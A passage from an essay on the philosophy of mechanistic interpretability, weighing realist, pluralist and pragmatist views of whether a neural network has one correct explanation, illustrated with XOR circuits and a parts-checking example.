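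The longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* supports this view with the no-miracles argument. Philosophers of science use that argument to defend belief in things nobody can see directly, such as electrons. If physics were badly wrong, its many successful new predictions would be a miracle, so it is probably close to the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice:

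1. Networks predict new data extremely well. This would be a miracle if their internal structure didn't correspond, at least roughly, to structure in the world, so there is something in a network to find.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer and passes causal tests. This would be a miracle if it were far from the ur-explanation, so it is probably close.

They conclude that we should be realists about features, and that the ur-explanation is unique.

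The argument gives much better reason to think that structure exists than that it is unique. An explanation's success is surprising only if few wrong explanations would also succeed. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates, only one is right, and a test passes the right one and 1% of the others. About 101 candidates pass, so one that passes has only about a 1% chance of being right. In the small XOR network, more than 45,000 explanations passed, so passing was clearly not surprising. Stricter tests reduce the problem, but we can't work out from the argument how strict they have to be.

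Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a faithful explanation is Nanda and colleagues' rotation account of modular addition. Later researchers disputed how such networks combine the two angles. A realist can reply that the later researchers still accept the circles, so the account was roughly right, as the argument predicts. But a roughly right account may not settle a disagreement about which algorithm the network runs.

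Even if an ur-explanation exists, people also might not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe possible "alien concepts" that are important to a network but that no human could grasp. They conjecture that most or all of the important behaviour is understandable, but give no argument for this.

### The pluralist case

Pluralists think that several descriptions of a network can be correct at once. This is uncontroversial for ordinary computers. "It sorts the list", "it uses mergesort" and "it moves these numbers between these locations in memory" can all be true of the same machine. Nobody would ask which is the real one, although a customer, a programmer and a chip designer would each find a different one useful. Sun and Toneva's result gives pluralists another argument, because it makes whether two algorithms count as the same depend on the level of detail.

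Under pluralism, some descriptions are still wrong. At the level of the hidden units, for example, the sum network uses the exclusion formula, not the two-case formula. Pluralists have to limit how activations are translated into variables, because unrestricted maps would make almost any algorithm fit.

Realists can accept much of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on a person's existing concepts and goals. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe may need a much more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it. They also quote a saying that we can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. The main disagreement is therefore about rival explanations at the same level of detail.

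Such rivals conflict when they make different predictions. In the network with two redundant pathways, the circuit with only A conflicts with the circuit with only B, because interventions can distinguish them. The two students' explanations of XOR, however, agree about every neuron. A realist may still want to know which student is right, but no experiment on the neurons could settle the question. It seems better here to accept the pluralist's view that both are acceptable ways of grouping the same sum.

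### The pragmatist case

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control a network, not by how close it is to the truth. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this approach can resolve the dispute about subspace interventions if researchers state what each explanation is for. If 85 circuits all support the same successful predictions and edits, it may not matter which one a researcher uses. Pragmatists can also test their claims now, before philosophers agree on what an algorithm is.

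Researchers disagree about how complete an understanding of a network to aim for. Neel Nanda would judge interpretability by how well it works on real models, even if the understanding it gives is partial. Leo Gao defends the more ambitious goal of finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change.

Gao's reason is one that pragmatists have to take seriously, because the usefulness of an explanation can depend on whether it is the right one. Two of the procedures that Sun and Toneva built into networks give a simple example. Suppose a network checks that a box contains parts 1, 2, 3 and 4, one of each. Engineers have two explanations of how it works:

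- The alternation account: it sorts the part numbers and accepts the box if they alternate between odd and even.
- The duplicate account: for each part, it counts how many parts have smaller numbers, and accepts the box if no two counts are equal.

While every box holds four parts numbered 1 to 4, the two accounts always agree, because the only way to alternate or to avoid duplicates is to have one of each. A pragmatist can use either. Now the factory introduces parts 5 and 6, and the engineers want to know which boxes the network will accept:

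| Parts in the box | Alternation account | Duplicate account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | accept | accept |
| 1, 2, 2, 4 | reject | reject |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | accept | accept |
| 1, 2, 4, 6 | reject | accept |

There are 15 ways to choose four different parts from six. The duplicate account predicts that the network will accept all 15, and the alternation account predicts that it will accept six. An engineer who picked an account because it had worked perfectly so far could be wrong about the other nine.

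The engineers only need to rule out rival accounts that predict different results for the new boxes. They don't need a complete and unique algorithm. If the alternation account is right, it makes no difference whether the network uses mergesort or insertion sort, because both put the parts in the same order. The easiest way to rule out the rivals is to run the network on 1, 2, 4, 6. If the engineers can't do that yet, they can look for an internal value that records whether a part number is odd or even, and change it while the network checks an ordinary box. The alternation account predicts that the network will then reject the box, while the duplicate account predicts that its answer will stay the same.
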